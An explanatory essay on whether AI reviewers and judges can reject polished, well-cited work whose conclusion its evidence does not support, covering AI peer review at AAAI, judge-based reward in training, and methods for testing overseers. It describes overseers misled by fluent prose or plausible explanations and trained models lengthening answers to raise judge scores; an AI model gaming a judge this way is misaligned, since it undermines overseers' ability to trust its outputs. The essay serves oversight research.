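# Can AI overseers reject fluent, well-cited work whose conclusion is wrong?

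## What an AI overseer judges, and how polished work can be wrong

An AI overseer is an AI model that evaluates work by a person or another model. It is usually a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, instructed to read a piece of work and return comments, a score or a verdict. An overseer that reads a whole research paper is called an AI reviewer, because it does the job of a peer reviewer, an expert who advises a journal or conference on whether to publish a submission. An overseer that scores a single answer, or picks the better of two, is called an AI judge.

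Either kind must be able to reject work. Some bad work is easy to reject because the text is garbled, the references do not exist, or the arithmetic is wrong. Work is harder to reject when it reads well and cites real sources accurately but reaches a conclusion that its evidence does not support.

### Where AI overseers work

Scientific publishing is the most visible place where AI judges finished work. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system wrote all of these reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar each. The system examined each paper in five passes (story, presentation,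 evaluations, correctness, significance), with tools for running code and searching the web, then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Each paper also received at least two human reviews, and the AI review contained no score or recommendation.

Economics journals have begun more cautiously. In August, Rousseau (2026) told members of the American Economic Association in *Annual Elections and Other Announcements* that the association's journals would use Refine, a commercial AI tool that looks for technical mistakes. Editors will use it only on papers that have received, or are close to receiving, an invitation to revise and resubmit. They will not use it to assess a paper's importance or screen submissions in bulk. The Econometric Society has a similar agreement, according to the company's statement in Marginal Revolution's *Solve for the (Refine) equilibrium* (2026).

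Official use of AI review is still rare. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 leading AI conferences and medical journals in May and found that only two, AAAI and a medical imaging journal, ran AI review themselves. Of the 48 medical journals, 28 forbade reviewers to use AI at all. Many reviewers use AI anyway; the paper cites a 2025 survey that put the share at 53 percent. Pressure to adopt AI review officially will probably grow. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid human experts that editors and authors had judged unusually good, and found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct.

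Developers also use AI judges to train other language models by reinforcement learning. The model being trained produces answers, each answer earns a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. In mathematics or programming, a simple program can often check the answer and set the reward. No such program exists for a medical explanation, so a judge model scores the answer against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, and that score becomes the reward.

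The choice of judge also shapes the trained model. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same small model with the same rubrics under five different judges. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the five trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339, up from 0.257 before training. The gap between the highest and lowest of the five scores was about half the gain from the best training run. Answers also grew longer under several of the judges. Under one, 97 percent of answers hit a 4,000-character limit, compared with about 4 percent before training. Under another, adding a length penalty shortened answers by more than half without lowering the score, so the extra text had not measurably improved it.

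A newer use of AI overseers is checking research by AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks, such as running an experiment and writing it up. Safety researchers care about this because AI developers rely on written safety assessments when deciding whether to release a model. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper for the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that a convincing but wrong assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous model in good faith.

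AI overseers already review documents of this sort. Before Anthropic released two new configurations of its Claude model in September 2026, staff asked an older model, Claude Mythos 5, to review a near-final draft of the chapter on the new model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). They asked whether the draft misrepresented anything or left out important concerns. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5 also had access to many of the company's internal discussion channels. It spot-checked figures against the underlying data and called the draft accurate and "unusually candid". It listed three omissions, including thin test coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours, but judged that none was a material misrepresentation. Anthropic agreed. However, the task was mainly to compare a summary with the discussion behind it. If the whole team had made the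 same mistake, it would have appeared in both, and the comparison would not have revealed it.

### From method to finding

A well-written paper can reach a false conclusion because the connection between two of its layers can be faulty even when the prose is good. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) divides a paper into four layers as the basis for a test of AI reviewers. The method is the experimental set-up, which produces results, such as the numbers in a table. Researchers draw conclusions from the results and summarize them in a finding, the contribution that the abstract announces.

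Soundness, on this account, builds from the bottom:

- A result is sound if the method follows good scientific practice and could plausibly have produced it.
- A conclusion *c* rests on a set of results, R(*c*). It is sound if every result in R(*c*) is sound and the results together support *c*.
- A finding *f* rests on a set of conclusions, C(*f*). It is sound if every conclusion in C(*f*) is sound and the conclusions together support *f*.

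The sets hold only what is necessary, so a single failure anywhere makes the finding unsound. If a finding rests on three conclusions with two results each, a reviewer has ten checks to make: six results against the method, three conclusions against their results, and the finding against the three conclusions. A paper can pass nine of these checks and still deserve rejection. Its finding may be true, but the reviewer can establish that the evidence in the paper does not show it.

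Changing very few words can break the link between a paper's evidence and its conclusion. Dycke and Gurevych had a language model edit published papers so that the reasoning failed but the text stayed fluent and coherent. One paper found that a speech model beat text-only systems and earlier speech models. In the edited copy, the model "outperforms all existing models", which is a broader claim than the paper's comparisons support. Another paper reported a 5 percent gain in accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems, and the edit added an even greater gain of 7 percent that no experiment had produced. In a third, the edit lowered a consistency score for ChatGPT in a table from 0.907 to 0.807, so the table no longer supported the conclusion that depended on the higher score. Other edits turned a correlation into a cause, reversed cause and effect, or deleted the condition under which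 a finding held.

Checking the method requires outside knowledge of what counts as good practice in the field. Checking the links above it requires little besides the paper itself, which contains both the numbers and the sentences about them. An AI reviewer with no laboratory and no raw data cannot rule out that the authors invented their measurements, but it has enough information to see when a claim goes beyond what a table supports.

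Dycke and Gurevych treat soundness and convincingness as independent properties of a paper. They borrow Aristotle's division of persuasion into logos (the appeal to reasoning), ethos (the credibility of the speaker) and pathos (the appeal to feeling). In a paper, the logos is the chain from method to finding. Authors also use ethos and pathos, because they have to interest people before anyone will check the paper. Polish here means whatever makes work convincing without bearing on its soundness, such as fluent sentences, clean layout, a confident tone and many citations.

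Citations belong in that list, even though checking references feels like checking the paper. An accurate citation shows that the cited work reported what the paper attributes to it. That sometimes matters to the chain, as when the method borrows a measure from earlier work, but a citation cannot show that the paper's own table supports its abstract.

Polish and correctness are conceptually independent, but they may well go together in practice, since people who are careful with experiments are often careful with their writing. This can tempt a hurried reader to treat polish as a sign of sound work. Polish is weaker evidence when a language model writes the prose, because the model can describe a careless study as fluently as a careful one.

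### A paper that ought to fail

In an invented paper, researchers say their new training method makes a chatbot more honest. They train the chatbot on 2,000 questions, then test it on 500 of those questions and 500 new ones. Graders mark each answer as honest or not.

| Test questions | Honest answers before training | Honest answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 500 from the training set | 60% | 84% |
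| 500 new | 60% | 60% |
| All 1,000 | 60% | 72% |

The abstract reports the rise from 60 to 72 percent in the bottom row and describes the method as making chatbots more honest. The writing is clear, the account of earlier work is fair, and every citation is accurate.

The numbers in this paper are correct, including the 12-point rise in honest answers across the whole test. The method is also defensible, because a careful researcher would test on new questions. But a finding about honesty in general requires the gain to carry over to questions outside the training set, and the middle row of the paper's table contradicts that. The results support only a narrower and much less interesting conclusion, that the chatbot gives better answers to questions it has practised on. Dycke and Gurevych call this kind of fault over-claiming and describe it as a common way for a paper to be unsound.

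### Noticing, judging and deciding

To reject this paper for the right reason, a reviewer must notice that the gain disappears on new questions, judge that this invalidates the finding, and base the verdict on that judgement. A reviewer can succeed at one step and still fail at the next.

To notice the problem, a reviewer has to compare the middle row of the table with the abstract. Neither is wrong on its own, so a reviewer that checks the text line by line for mistakes may pass over both. AI reviewers are also known to have trouble with tables, and authors and committee members who commented on the AAAI reviews complained of misread tables and equations. The authors could hide the problem better by deleting the middle row and reporting only the average, because a reviewer would then have to ask for a number that isn't in the paper. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*,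 planted errors in psychology papers and tested a range of AI systems on them. The errors that every system missed were all deletions.

Suppose the reviewer does see the flat row and writes, as the ninth comment of twelve, that results on new questions look weaker and that the authors might discuss this. The reviewer has misjudged the problem, because the flat row is evidence against the finding and a better discussion section would not change that. The AAAI system also had trouble ranking problems by seriousness. In the survey by Biswas and colleagues, respondents rated the AI reviews above human ones for identifying technical errors, but also found them more likely to overemphasise minor issues. The most frequent complaint in written comments was that the AI reviews judged a paper's novelty, significance and impact poorly.

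Long reviews make the misjudgement easier. Fichtl and colleagues had GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, review submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Its reviews contained a median of 36 separate concerns, against 11 in human reviews. GPT-5 proposed a remedy for every weakness it raised, while human reviewers did so for 69 percent, and its remedies were more often further experiments or analyses. Asking for another experiment is sensible when evidence is missing, but it would be the wrong response to the honesty paper, because the authors have already run the experiment and the result contradicted their conclusion.

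Who makes the final decision depends on how the AI judge is used. At AAAI, people decided, and only 13.8 percent of the committee members who answered the survey said that the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. The American Economic Association passes Refine's comments to authors and encourages them to address only the suggestions they find useful. In both cases, a correct and fatal objection can have no effect. In training, the judge's score is the reward, with no human decision in between, so a flaw that the judge noticed but did not count in the score has no effect on the model.

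An AI reviewer that does give a verdict may be generous. On 50 ICLR submissions, Fichtl and colleagues found that GPT-5 gave rejected papers an average score of 6.4, higher than the 5.2 average that human reviewers gave accepted papers. GPT-5's ranking of the papers still agreed moderately with the human reviewers' ranking, so its scores carried some information about quality even though nearly all were high.

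A reviewer can also reach the right verdict by accident. If it rejects the honesty paper because 500 new questions seem too few, it would just as readily reject a version in which results improved as much on the new questions as on the old ones.

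## How to measure whether a reviewer responds to errors or to polish

An AI reviewer may reject the invented honesty paper for the wrong reason, or because it rejects most of what it reads. To find out whether the flaw affected the verdict, a tester needs to give the reviewer a copy of the paper without the flaw and see whether the verdict changes.

### Matched versions of one paper

Matched versions are copies of one paper that differ in a single respect. In the flawed version of the honesty paper, the share of honest answers rises from 60 to 84 percent on practised questions but stays at 60 percent on new ones. In the sound version, it rises from 60 to 72 percent on both. The average is 72 percent in each version, so the abstract, method and citations can be identical. Only two numbers in the table differ, and they determine whether the paper supports its claim. A reviewer that always treats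 the two versions alike is not using those numbers.

The tester writes both the sound copy and the unsound copy in a plain style and a polished one, which makes four versions. The polished style might have smoother sentences, a more confident tone and thirty extra references, and these changes must be the same in both copies. A reviewer that responds to errors will reject the unsound copies more often in either style, while one that responds to polish will accept the polished copies more often whether or not they are sound. A reviewer can do both. Polish can also hide flaws, making the reviewer worse at telling sound copies from unsound ones, and the tester needs all four versions to detect this.

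AI reviewers suit this design better than people do, because a tester can give all four versions to the same model in separate sessions, while a human referee would recognise the paper the second time. But a model's verdict can vary from run to run and shift with trivial changes. In *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, Yang and Wang (2026) scored papers with two small models trained to predict acceptance. Adding a single space to a paper moved its score about half as much as rewriting a paragraph did. Testers therefore need to know how large a difference chance produces. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), a model rewrote the language of 504 submissions to the ICLR conference, half of them accepted, and each AI reviewer also reviewed ten papers ten times.

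Comparing papers that happen to be well written with papers that happen not to be would be easier, but the result would depend on whether they were written with a language model. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that complex writing went with better peer-review outcomes in manuscripts written without a language model, and with worse outcomes in manuscripts written with one. A reviewer that simply rewarded complex prose would therefore appear to judge the first group well and the second badly, even if it never checked the results in either.

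Rewriting a paper without changing its claims is hard. In a pilot, Yang and Wang had a model produce 28 rewrites of whole papers, and none passed their checks. The rewrites dropped hedges, altered claims of novelty, or blurred the line between what the researchers intended and what they had achieved. When the model rewrote one paragraph at a time, about 70 percent of the edits passed. These changes matter because dropping a "may" can turn a supported claim into an overclaim, which makes the polished copy less sound. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that review scores rose with the share of a paper that a model had polished while preserving content such as the reported results. This is evidence that the reviewers favored polish, but the model could have changed hedges even while preserving the results.

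Edits that change a paper's soundness need the same care. Yang and Wang also deleted a result that supported one of a paper's main claims, and compared the effect with deleting a similar length of background text. Neither model's scores differed detectably between the two deletions. But when one of the researchers checked 20 of the result deletions by hand, six had left the paper incoherent, with an empty heading or an experiment count that was no longer correct. The comparison therefore mixed the effects of missing evidence and clumsy editing, and Yang and Wang do not conclude that the models ignored content.

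The same design can test whether a reviewer favours a congenial finding, meaning one that agrees with what it already believes or hopes. The tester reverses the direction of the result and leaves the method alone, as the psychologist Michael Mahoney did with human referees in the 1970s. For the honesty paper, the four versions could look like this, with 60 percent honest answers before training in every case:

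| Version | Practised questions, after training | New questions, after training | All questions, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, "training makes chatbots more honest" | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Unsound, "training makes chatbots more honest" | 84% | 60% | 72% |
| Sound, "training makes chatbots less honest" | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| Unsound, "training makes chatbots less honest" | 36% | 60% | 48% |

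The flaw is equally serious whichever way the result points, so a reviewer that catches it only when the result is unwelcome is applying a double standard. The tester must first find out which result the reviewer would welcome, for instance by asking it in a separate session what it expects such training to do. The wording of the task also matters, because a reviewer asked whether the finding is true can reasonably draw on what it already knows and doubt a surprising result. Asking whether the results support the conclusion avoids this, since prior belief has no bearing on the answer.

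Comparing different papers is a weaker test. *LLM-REVal* paired papers that diagnosed the limitations of AI models with similar papers that proposed new methods, and three AI reviewers gave the papers about limitations lower scores. The reviewers may well dislike bad news about AI, but the paired papers can also differ in ways that the pairing did not control for.

### Discernment and leniency

A tester needs to measure both the share of unsound papers that a reviewer rejects (H) and the share of sound papers that it rejects (the false-alarm rate, F). H alone is not enough, because a reviewer that rejects everything scores 100 percent on it.

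Many tests have not measured false alarms. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) list eleven earlier AI reviewing systems and benchmarks in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. By their count, only one measured false alarms on clean papers, and another did so in part. Litvak did not measure them either. The systems that caught more of Litvak's planted errors also tended to make more comments, so part of their lead may have come from raising more objections overall.

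Overall accuracy doesn't show which kind of error a judge makes. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares 60 judges, each a different combination of model, prompt and rating scale, with accuracies between 92.7 and 98.3 percent. On one difficult subset, some judges made only false-positive errors and others made only false-negative errors. Longer and more detailed prompts nearly always made the judges stricter.

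Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates a reviewer's discernment from its leniency, both of which affect its rejection rate. Suppose that the reviewer judges how troubling each paper looks and rejects those that pass a threshold. Suppose also that its impressions of sound papers form a bell curve, and that its impressions of unsound papers form another of the same width, shifted towards more trouble. Discernment, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. Leniency, written c, is how far the threshold sits above the midpoint between the centres. If c is positive, a paper must look worse than the midpoint before the reviewer rejects it.

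Both quantities follow from H and F. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(50%) = 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Put the centre of the sound papers at 0, the centre of the unsound papers at d′ and the threshold at t. The reviewer then rejects a share F of sound papers with z(F) = −t, and a share H of unsound papers with z(H) = d′ − t. Subtracting one from the other gives

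d′ = z(H) − z(F).

The midpoint lies at d′/2, and the distance from there to the threshold is t − d′/2, which works out as

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

Suppose a reviewer rejects 70 percent of unsound papers and 20 percent of sound ones when they are plainly written. When the same papers are polished, it rejects 45 percent of the unsound ones. How to interpret this drop depends on how many of the polished sound papers it rejects. The table gives two possibilities, and its last column assumes that 20 percent of submissions are unsound.

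| Papers | H | F | Discernment d′ | Leniency c | Unsound share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 | 9% |
| Polished, if F falls to 8% | 45% | 8% | 1.28 | 0.77 | 13% |
| Polished, if F stays at 20% | 45% | 20% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 15% |

If false alarms fall from 20 percent to 8 percent, the reviewer separates sound from unsound papers almost as well as before and has mainly become more willing to accept papers. If false alarms stay at 20 percent, the reviewer's ability to tell the two apart has roughly halved, because polish has made unsound papers look more like sound ones.

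The remedies also differ. If d′ is 1.28, an editor could correct the leniency by making the reviewer stricter with polished papers. A threshold that again rejected 20 percent of sound papers would catch about 67 percent of unsound ones, close to the original 70. If d′ is 0.72, the reviewer could catch 70 percent again only by rejecting about 42 percent of sound papers, so the editor would need a better reviewer or a way to help this one find the flaws.

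Even when polish changes only the reviewer's leniency, readers are worse off because a larger share of the accepted papers is unsound. Out of 1,000 plain submissions, 200 of them unsound, the reviewer accepts 60 unsound papers and 640 sound ones, so about 9 percent of what it accepts is unsound. Out of 1,000 polished submissions, it accepts 110 unsound papers and 736 sound ones, which raises the unsound share to 13 percent. Its overall accuracy still improves from 78 to 83 percent, because most submissions are sound and it accepts more of them. The lenient reviewer accepts 50 more unsound papers and rejects 96 fewer sound ones, so the change does more harm than good if accepting an unsound paper is more than about twice as harmful as rejecting a sound one.

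Polish also has to be the same in sound and unsound copies, or the difference in polish will distort d′. Suppose a tester gives the same reviewer a set of papers in which only the unsound ones are polished. The reviewer rejects 45 percent of the unsound papers and 20 percent of the sound ones, for a d′ of 0.72. This understates the reviewer's discernment, which is 1.28 when both kinds of paper are polished. If only the sound papers are polished, the rates are 70 and 8 percent, and the resulting d′ of 1.93 overstates it.

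Two experiments from 2026 used the crossed design on AI judges, and convincing extra text raised leniency in one and lowered it in the other. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about images such as medical scans and charts. Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42 percent of wrong answers and 23 percent of correct ones. When a short, plausible explanation was attached to the same answers, those rates fell to 30 and 13 percent. Average discernment did not clearly change, while leniency rose by about 0.39 (Cai and colleagues write c with the opposite sign). Accuracy fell by less than two points, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of the effect. Generic explanations that gave no support for the particular answer made the judges very slightly stricter.

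Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave five AI overseers recommendations, such as a restaurant that had to meet several criteria. Each recommendation was either correct or broke one criterion, and the overseers saw anything from no account of how it had been checked to a detailed one. More detailed accounts made the overseers stricter. In the condition where the evidence did not show which option it described, they rejected 39 percent of correct recommendations that came without an account and 60 percent of those with a detailed one. They caught about 99 percent of the faulty recommendations throughout. Accuracy fell from 80 to 70 percent, but d′, which measures the ability to tell correct recommendations from faulty ones, did not fall. The overseers became more inclined to reject, as shown by the change in c, the measure of bias, from −0.94 to −1.59. They always had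 the proof of each error in front of them, so the experiment could not show whether a detailed account would help to hide a subtler error.

Hit rates that high also cause a technical problem, because z(100%) is infinite. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) and Chen and colleagues apply the usual correction, which adds half a rejection to each count and one paper to each total. A reviewer that rejects 20 out of 20 unsound papers then gets a hit rate of 20.5/21, or about 98 percent. When the hit rate is close to 100 percent, d′ depends heavily on this correction and on the number of papers, so a good test needs errors that the reviewer sometimes misses.

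The formulas also assume that the two bell curves have the same width and don't shift when the threshold moves. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested the second assumption on language models and found that changes meant to move only the threshold also moved d′, by 0.14 on average and in no consistent direction. The drop from 1.37 to 1.28 in the worked example is smaller than that. With 100 separate papers behind each percentage, chance alone can easily produce a half-point difference in d′, so a study of that size is large enough to distinguish 1.37 from 0.72 but not from 1.28. The paper concludes from the same experiments that leniency is a property of the model and prompt together, so a tester who compares plain and polished papers has to keep the prompt fixed.

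Some researchers avoid these assumptions by subtracting F from H. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) does this with faulty answers and matched correct ones, and counts a catch only when the judge names the planted fault. In the worked example, H − F is 50 points for plain papers and 37 for polished ones if false alarms on the polished papers fall to 8 percent. By this measure the reviewer has lost about a quarter of its ability, while d′ suggests that it has lost almost none. The measures disagree because d′ assumes bell curves, and with bell curves H − F shrinks as the threshold moves away from the midpoint, even when the curves do not move. Reporting H and F lets readers calculate either measure.

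### A study in which broken reasoning made no difference

Dycke and Gurevych used matched versions of papers to test whether broken reasoning changes AI reviews at all. They started with accepted papers from six AI and language-processing conferences, expecting most to be sound, and kept 133 that reported empirical findings. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, traced the reasoning from method to finding in each paper and then broke a step in it. This produced 391 altered copies, each with one kind of flaw, such as an over-claim or a changed result.

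The researchers also used another small model to make 540 copies with harmless edits, which switched sentences between active and passive voice, changed American spelling to British, introduced minor language mistakes, or rearranged the layout. Any edit may change an AI review a little, so the harmless copies show how much change to expect when the reasoning is intact. The damaged and harmless copies differed from the originals by broadly similar amounts of text.

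For every copy, Dycke and Gurevych compared the AI review with the same system's review of the original paper, using three measures:

- the number of topics in the review that concern the paper's research logic, which should go up when the reasoning is broken;
- the share of the review's statements that are positive, which should go down;
- the overall score, which should also go down.

The twelve systems tested were nine general-purpose models with a reviewing prompt (including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3), one system in which several AI agents discussed the paper, and two models trained on peer reviews. In all twelve, broken reasoning changed none of the three measures significantly more than harmless edits did. Two of the 36 comparisons were significant before correction for multiple tests, about as many as chance would produce, but neither was significant afterward.

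A null result could also mean that the measures were too crude to detect a response. To check this, Dycke and Gurevych built an artificial reviewer, the oracle. It paraphrased GPT-4o-mini's review of the original paper, and for damaged copies it added a comment naming the flaw and lowered the score. All three measures detected the oracle's response. On a combined index, which compares the gap between damaged and harmless copies with the normal spread of the reviews, the oracle scored 1.70 and the best real system scored 0.13.

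The check shows that the study would have detected a reviewer that caught every flaw. It is less informative about a reviewer that catches only some, because the oracle's reviews were paraphrases and varied little otherwise. Statements in the oracle's reviews of original papers and harmless copies overlapped by 96 percent, compared with 27 to 57 percent for the real systems tested. With that much noise, averaging could hide an occasional correct objection, especially as the study did not look for comments on the particular flaw. The low overlap is also a useful finding, since it means that a change of spelling or voice could replace much of a review's content.

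The damaged copies were imperfect too. Three researchers examined 92 of them, drawn from ten papers, and judged that about 90 percent of the edits harmed the paper's soundness. They often disagreed, for example about whether inserting the word "significant" made a false statistical claim. If one edit in ten did no harm, the average effect would be slightly smaller, but a strong response would still be detectable.

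The result is good evidence that the systems of the time rarely let broken reasoning affect their reviews. It is weaker evidence about current ones, because all the models predate 2026, and in planted-error tests from 2026 the best systems caught roughly 70 to 80 percent of the errors. The study also did not include accept-or-reject decisions, so it gives no values for H and F. It varied soundness thoroughly, but its harmless edits were not designed to make a paper more convincing, so it did not measure the effect of polish.

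### Where the right answers come from

To calculate H and F, a tester has to know which papers are sound. Planting errors is the most convenient way to know this, because the tester knows what is wrong and where, can make as many examples as the budget allows, and has the original paper as a clean copy. Zubeldia and colleagues also used preprints posted after the models' training data ended, so that a reviewer couldn't spot an edit by remembering the original text.

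The main weakness of planted errors is that nobody knows how closely they resemble real ones. Litvak drew errors evenly from a list of 62 types, while real papers probably contain some types far more often than others. The tester also decides how hard the errors are. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models found nearly every error, and several rounds of revision followed. A reviewer that finds 70 percent of one set of planted errors therefore won't necessarily find 70 percent of the errors in a journal.

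Clean copies can also contain errors, because published papers and preprints have mistakes of their own. Zubeldia and colleagues therefore checked the clear objections that reviewers raised against clean copies, partly with other AI models and partly by running calculations. For most systems, fewer than 10 percent of the objections were wrong. That share of objections can't be used as F, which is a share of papers. If a reviewer raises 30 objections per paper and each has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, nearly four sound papers in five will receive at least one false objection. A rule that rejected any paper with an objection would then have a very high false-alarm rate.

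In both Litvak's test and that of Zubeldia and colleagues, AI models also decided whether a review had mentioned each planted error. Zubeldia and colleagues used three models from different companies, which all agreed 93.5 percent of the time, and compared the procedure with a human annotator on one paper. The agreement suggests that the judgments are consistent, but the models could still all make the same mistake.

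Retracted papers contain mistakes made by real authors, so tests built on them don't need artificial errors. Dycke and Gurevych point out that such tests depend on public retraction records and often involve faults, such as plagiarised figures, that a reviewer cannot find without outside information. A retracted paper also has no matching version without the error, and a model may have read the retraction notice during training. Perhaps most importantly, someone has already caught these errors, so they are a poor guide to mistakes convincing enough to go unnoticed, which matter most for polished work.

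A tester can also use tasks that a specialist can judge easily but a non-specialist cannot, as Bowkis and colleagues suggest. The specialist supplies the right answer, and the tester sees whether a review procedure helps non-specialists reach it. Experts can also judge whether an objection matters, which planted errors seldom test. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. When an AI reviewer complained about a method's accuracy, one scientist replied that the aim may have been to nearly match existing accuracy with less computation. The reviewer should have asked whether the method really used less.

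Expert judgement is expensive, and experts disagree, as the three researchers who checked the damaged copies did. It also cannot reveal an error that the experts share. Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned with hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether; a panel of those physicists would have marked down a reviewer who doubted it.

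Bowkis and colleagues therefore also suggest using research problems that people solved after a model's training data ended, so that the tester has a solution that was not in the training data. Of the four sources, this one is closest to the situation that worries safety researchers, because it can expose errors that everyone shared at the time. They report no test of the idea. Suitable results are scarce, and each new model makes some of them unusable because its training data extend further.

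Later research can show whether a finding was true, but not whether the original paper supported it, since careless studies are sometimes right and careful ones sometimes wrong. A reviewer scored against later research could do well without reading the evidence if it accepted whatever it already believed and those beliefs were correct. To rule this out, a tester could take papers with findings that later research confirmed, alter one copy of each so that the results no longer support the conclusion, and check whether the reviewer still accepts the altered copies.

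## Experiments in which human referees favoured findings they agreed with

In the 1970s, psychologists began sending human referees versions of the same study that differed only in their results. In most of these experiments, referees judged the study more favourably when they agreed with the results, and in two they also noticed fewer of its mistakes. The size of the effect varies widely, and the most striking figures come from very small groups of referees.

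### Mahoney's five manuscripts

In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) chose a dispute on which he could guess the referees' views. Some psychologists had argued that rewarding children for an activity makes them lose interest in it once the rewards stop. Behaviourists, who recommended rewards as a teaching method, almost unanimously disagreed. Mahoney selected 75 referees from the reviewer list of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which promoted behaviourist methods, and assumed that they held the behaviourist view. He asked each to referee a short article, supposedly for a volume on behaviour modification.

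The article described a made-up experiment. One group of preschool children won toys for solving more puzzles, a second could play with the puzzles without prizes, and a third had no access to them. The researchers supposedly began measuring each group's interest in the puzzles six weeks after the prizes stopped.

Every referee read the same introduction and methods, which an associate editor of the journal had approved as meeting its standards. The rest came in five versions. In one, the rewarded children kept their interest, as behaviourists would expect. In another, Mahoney swapped the data for the rewarded and unrewarded children, so that rewards appeared to do harm. A third version had no results. The other two had ambiguous results, which the discussion interpreted as supporting the behaviourist view in one version and as contradicting it in the other.

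Sixty-seven referees returned reviews. Mahoney scored their ratings of the methodology as 0 (poor), 2 (marginal), 4 (adequate) or 6 (good), and their recommendations as 0 (reject), 2 (accept with major revisions), 4 (accept with minor revisions) or 6 (accept).

| Version | Referees | Methodology | Recommendation | Noticed an accidental error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congenial results | 12 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 25% |
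| Uncongenial results | 14 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71.4% |
| No results | 14 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 35.7% |
| Ambiguous results, congenial discussion | 13 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 53.8% |
| Ambiguous results, uncongenial discussion | 14 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 28.6% |

Referees rated the methodology slightly better than adequate when the results agreed with their views, and little better than marginal when the results conflicted with them. One referee who read the version with agreeable results called it "an excellent paper" with "little to criticize", while a referee who read the version with disagreeable results found it "difficult to decide where to begin" listing the problems. Ratings of the topic's relevance hardly differed between the two versions (5.2 and 4.9), so disagreeable results did not simply lower every score.

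Referees who saw no results rated the study about as generously as those who saw results they agreed with, which suggests that they had no great objection to it unless the data contradicted their views. Mahoney proposed asking referees to judge the question and methods before seeing the results, now known as results-blind review. Papers with ambiguous results were rated lowest, even when the discussion favoured the referee's view. In this experiment the data influenced referees far more than the interpretation did.

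The error in the last column was a typing mistake that Mahoney had overlooked. According to the methods section, the researchers had divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Referees who received results also saw a table with data for twelve children. Only 3 of the 12 referees who saw results they agreed with pointed out the mistake, compared with 10 of the 14 who saw results they disagreed with and 5 of the 14 who saw no results. Disagreement may therefore have made referees more careful to a greater extent than agreement made them careless, although the referees without results had one clue fewer.

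The groups were so small that if one more of the 12 referees had noticed the error, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant. In the two groups with ambiguous results, the pattern was reversed, and more referees noticed the error when the discussion was congenial. Referees who read the same version also disagreed widely. Mahoney measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, and found 0.03 for methodology and 0.30 for the recommendation. The referees had predicted about 0.7 for both. Random assignment protects the comparison from systematic bias, but when referees differ this much, chance differences in who is assigned to each group can change an average considerably.

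The experiment also used only one manuscript in one field. Mahoney inferred the referees' beliefs from the journal they reviewed for, and presumably all of them were behaviourists. Psychologists who weren't behaviourists might also have found the version that went against behaviourism less convincing.

### A medical trial with five planted errors

Emerson, Warme and colleagues (2010) ran a larger experiment with 210 reviewers from two orthopaedic journals. They used two versions of a manuscript about a fictitious trial of antibiotics for patients having joint replacements or spinal surgery. All the patients received a dose before the operation, and half continued to take antibiotics for 24 hours afterwards. One treatment prevented infections better than the other in the positive version, but not in the no-difference version. The manuscripts were otherwise the same, including five planted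 errors.

The reviewers had agreed that they might receive a test manuscript during the year, but nobody told them when it arrived. Science News' *Journal bias*, a report from the 2009 congress where the team presented its results, lists the reviewers' recommendations separately for each journal.

| | Positive version | No-difference version |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended publication, both journals | 97.3% | 80.0% |
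| *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* | 98% | 71% |
| *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research* | 97% | 90% |
| Planted errors found, out of five | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Score for the methods section | 8.24 | 7.53 |

The overall gap was 17 points, but it was 27 points at *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* and only 7 points at *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*, where it could have been due to chance. This is a reason not to expect the same bias everywhere, although a significant result at one journal and a non-significant one at the other do not prove that the journals differ.

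According to *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, reviewers also gave higher scores to the methods section of the positive version, even though the section was identical in both. They missed most of the planted errors in both versions, but found only about 8 percent in the positive version, compared with 17 percent in the other.

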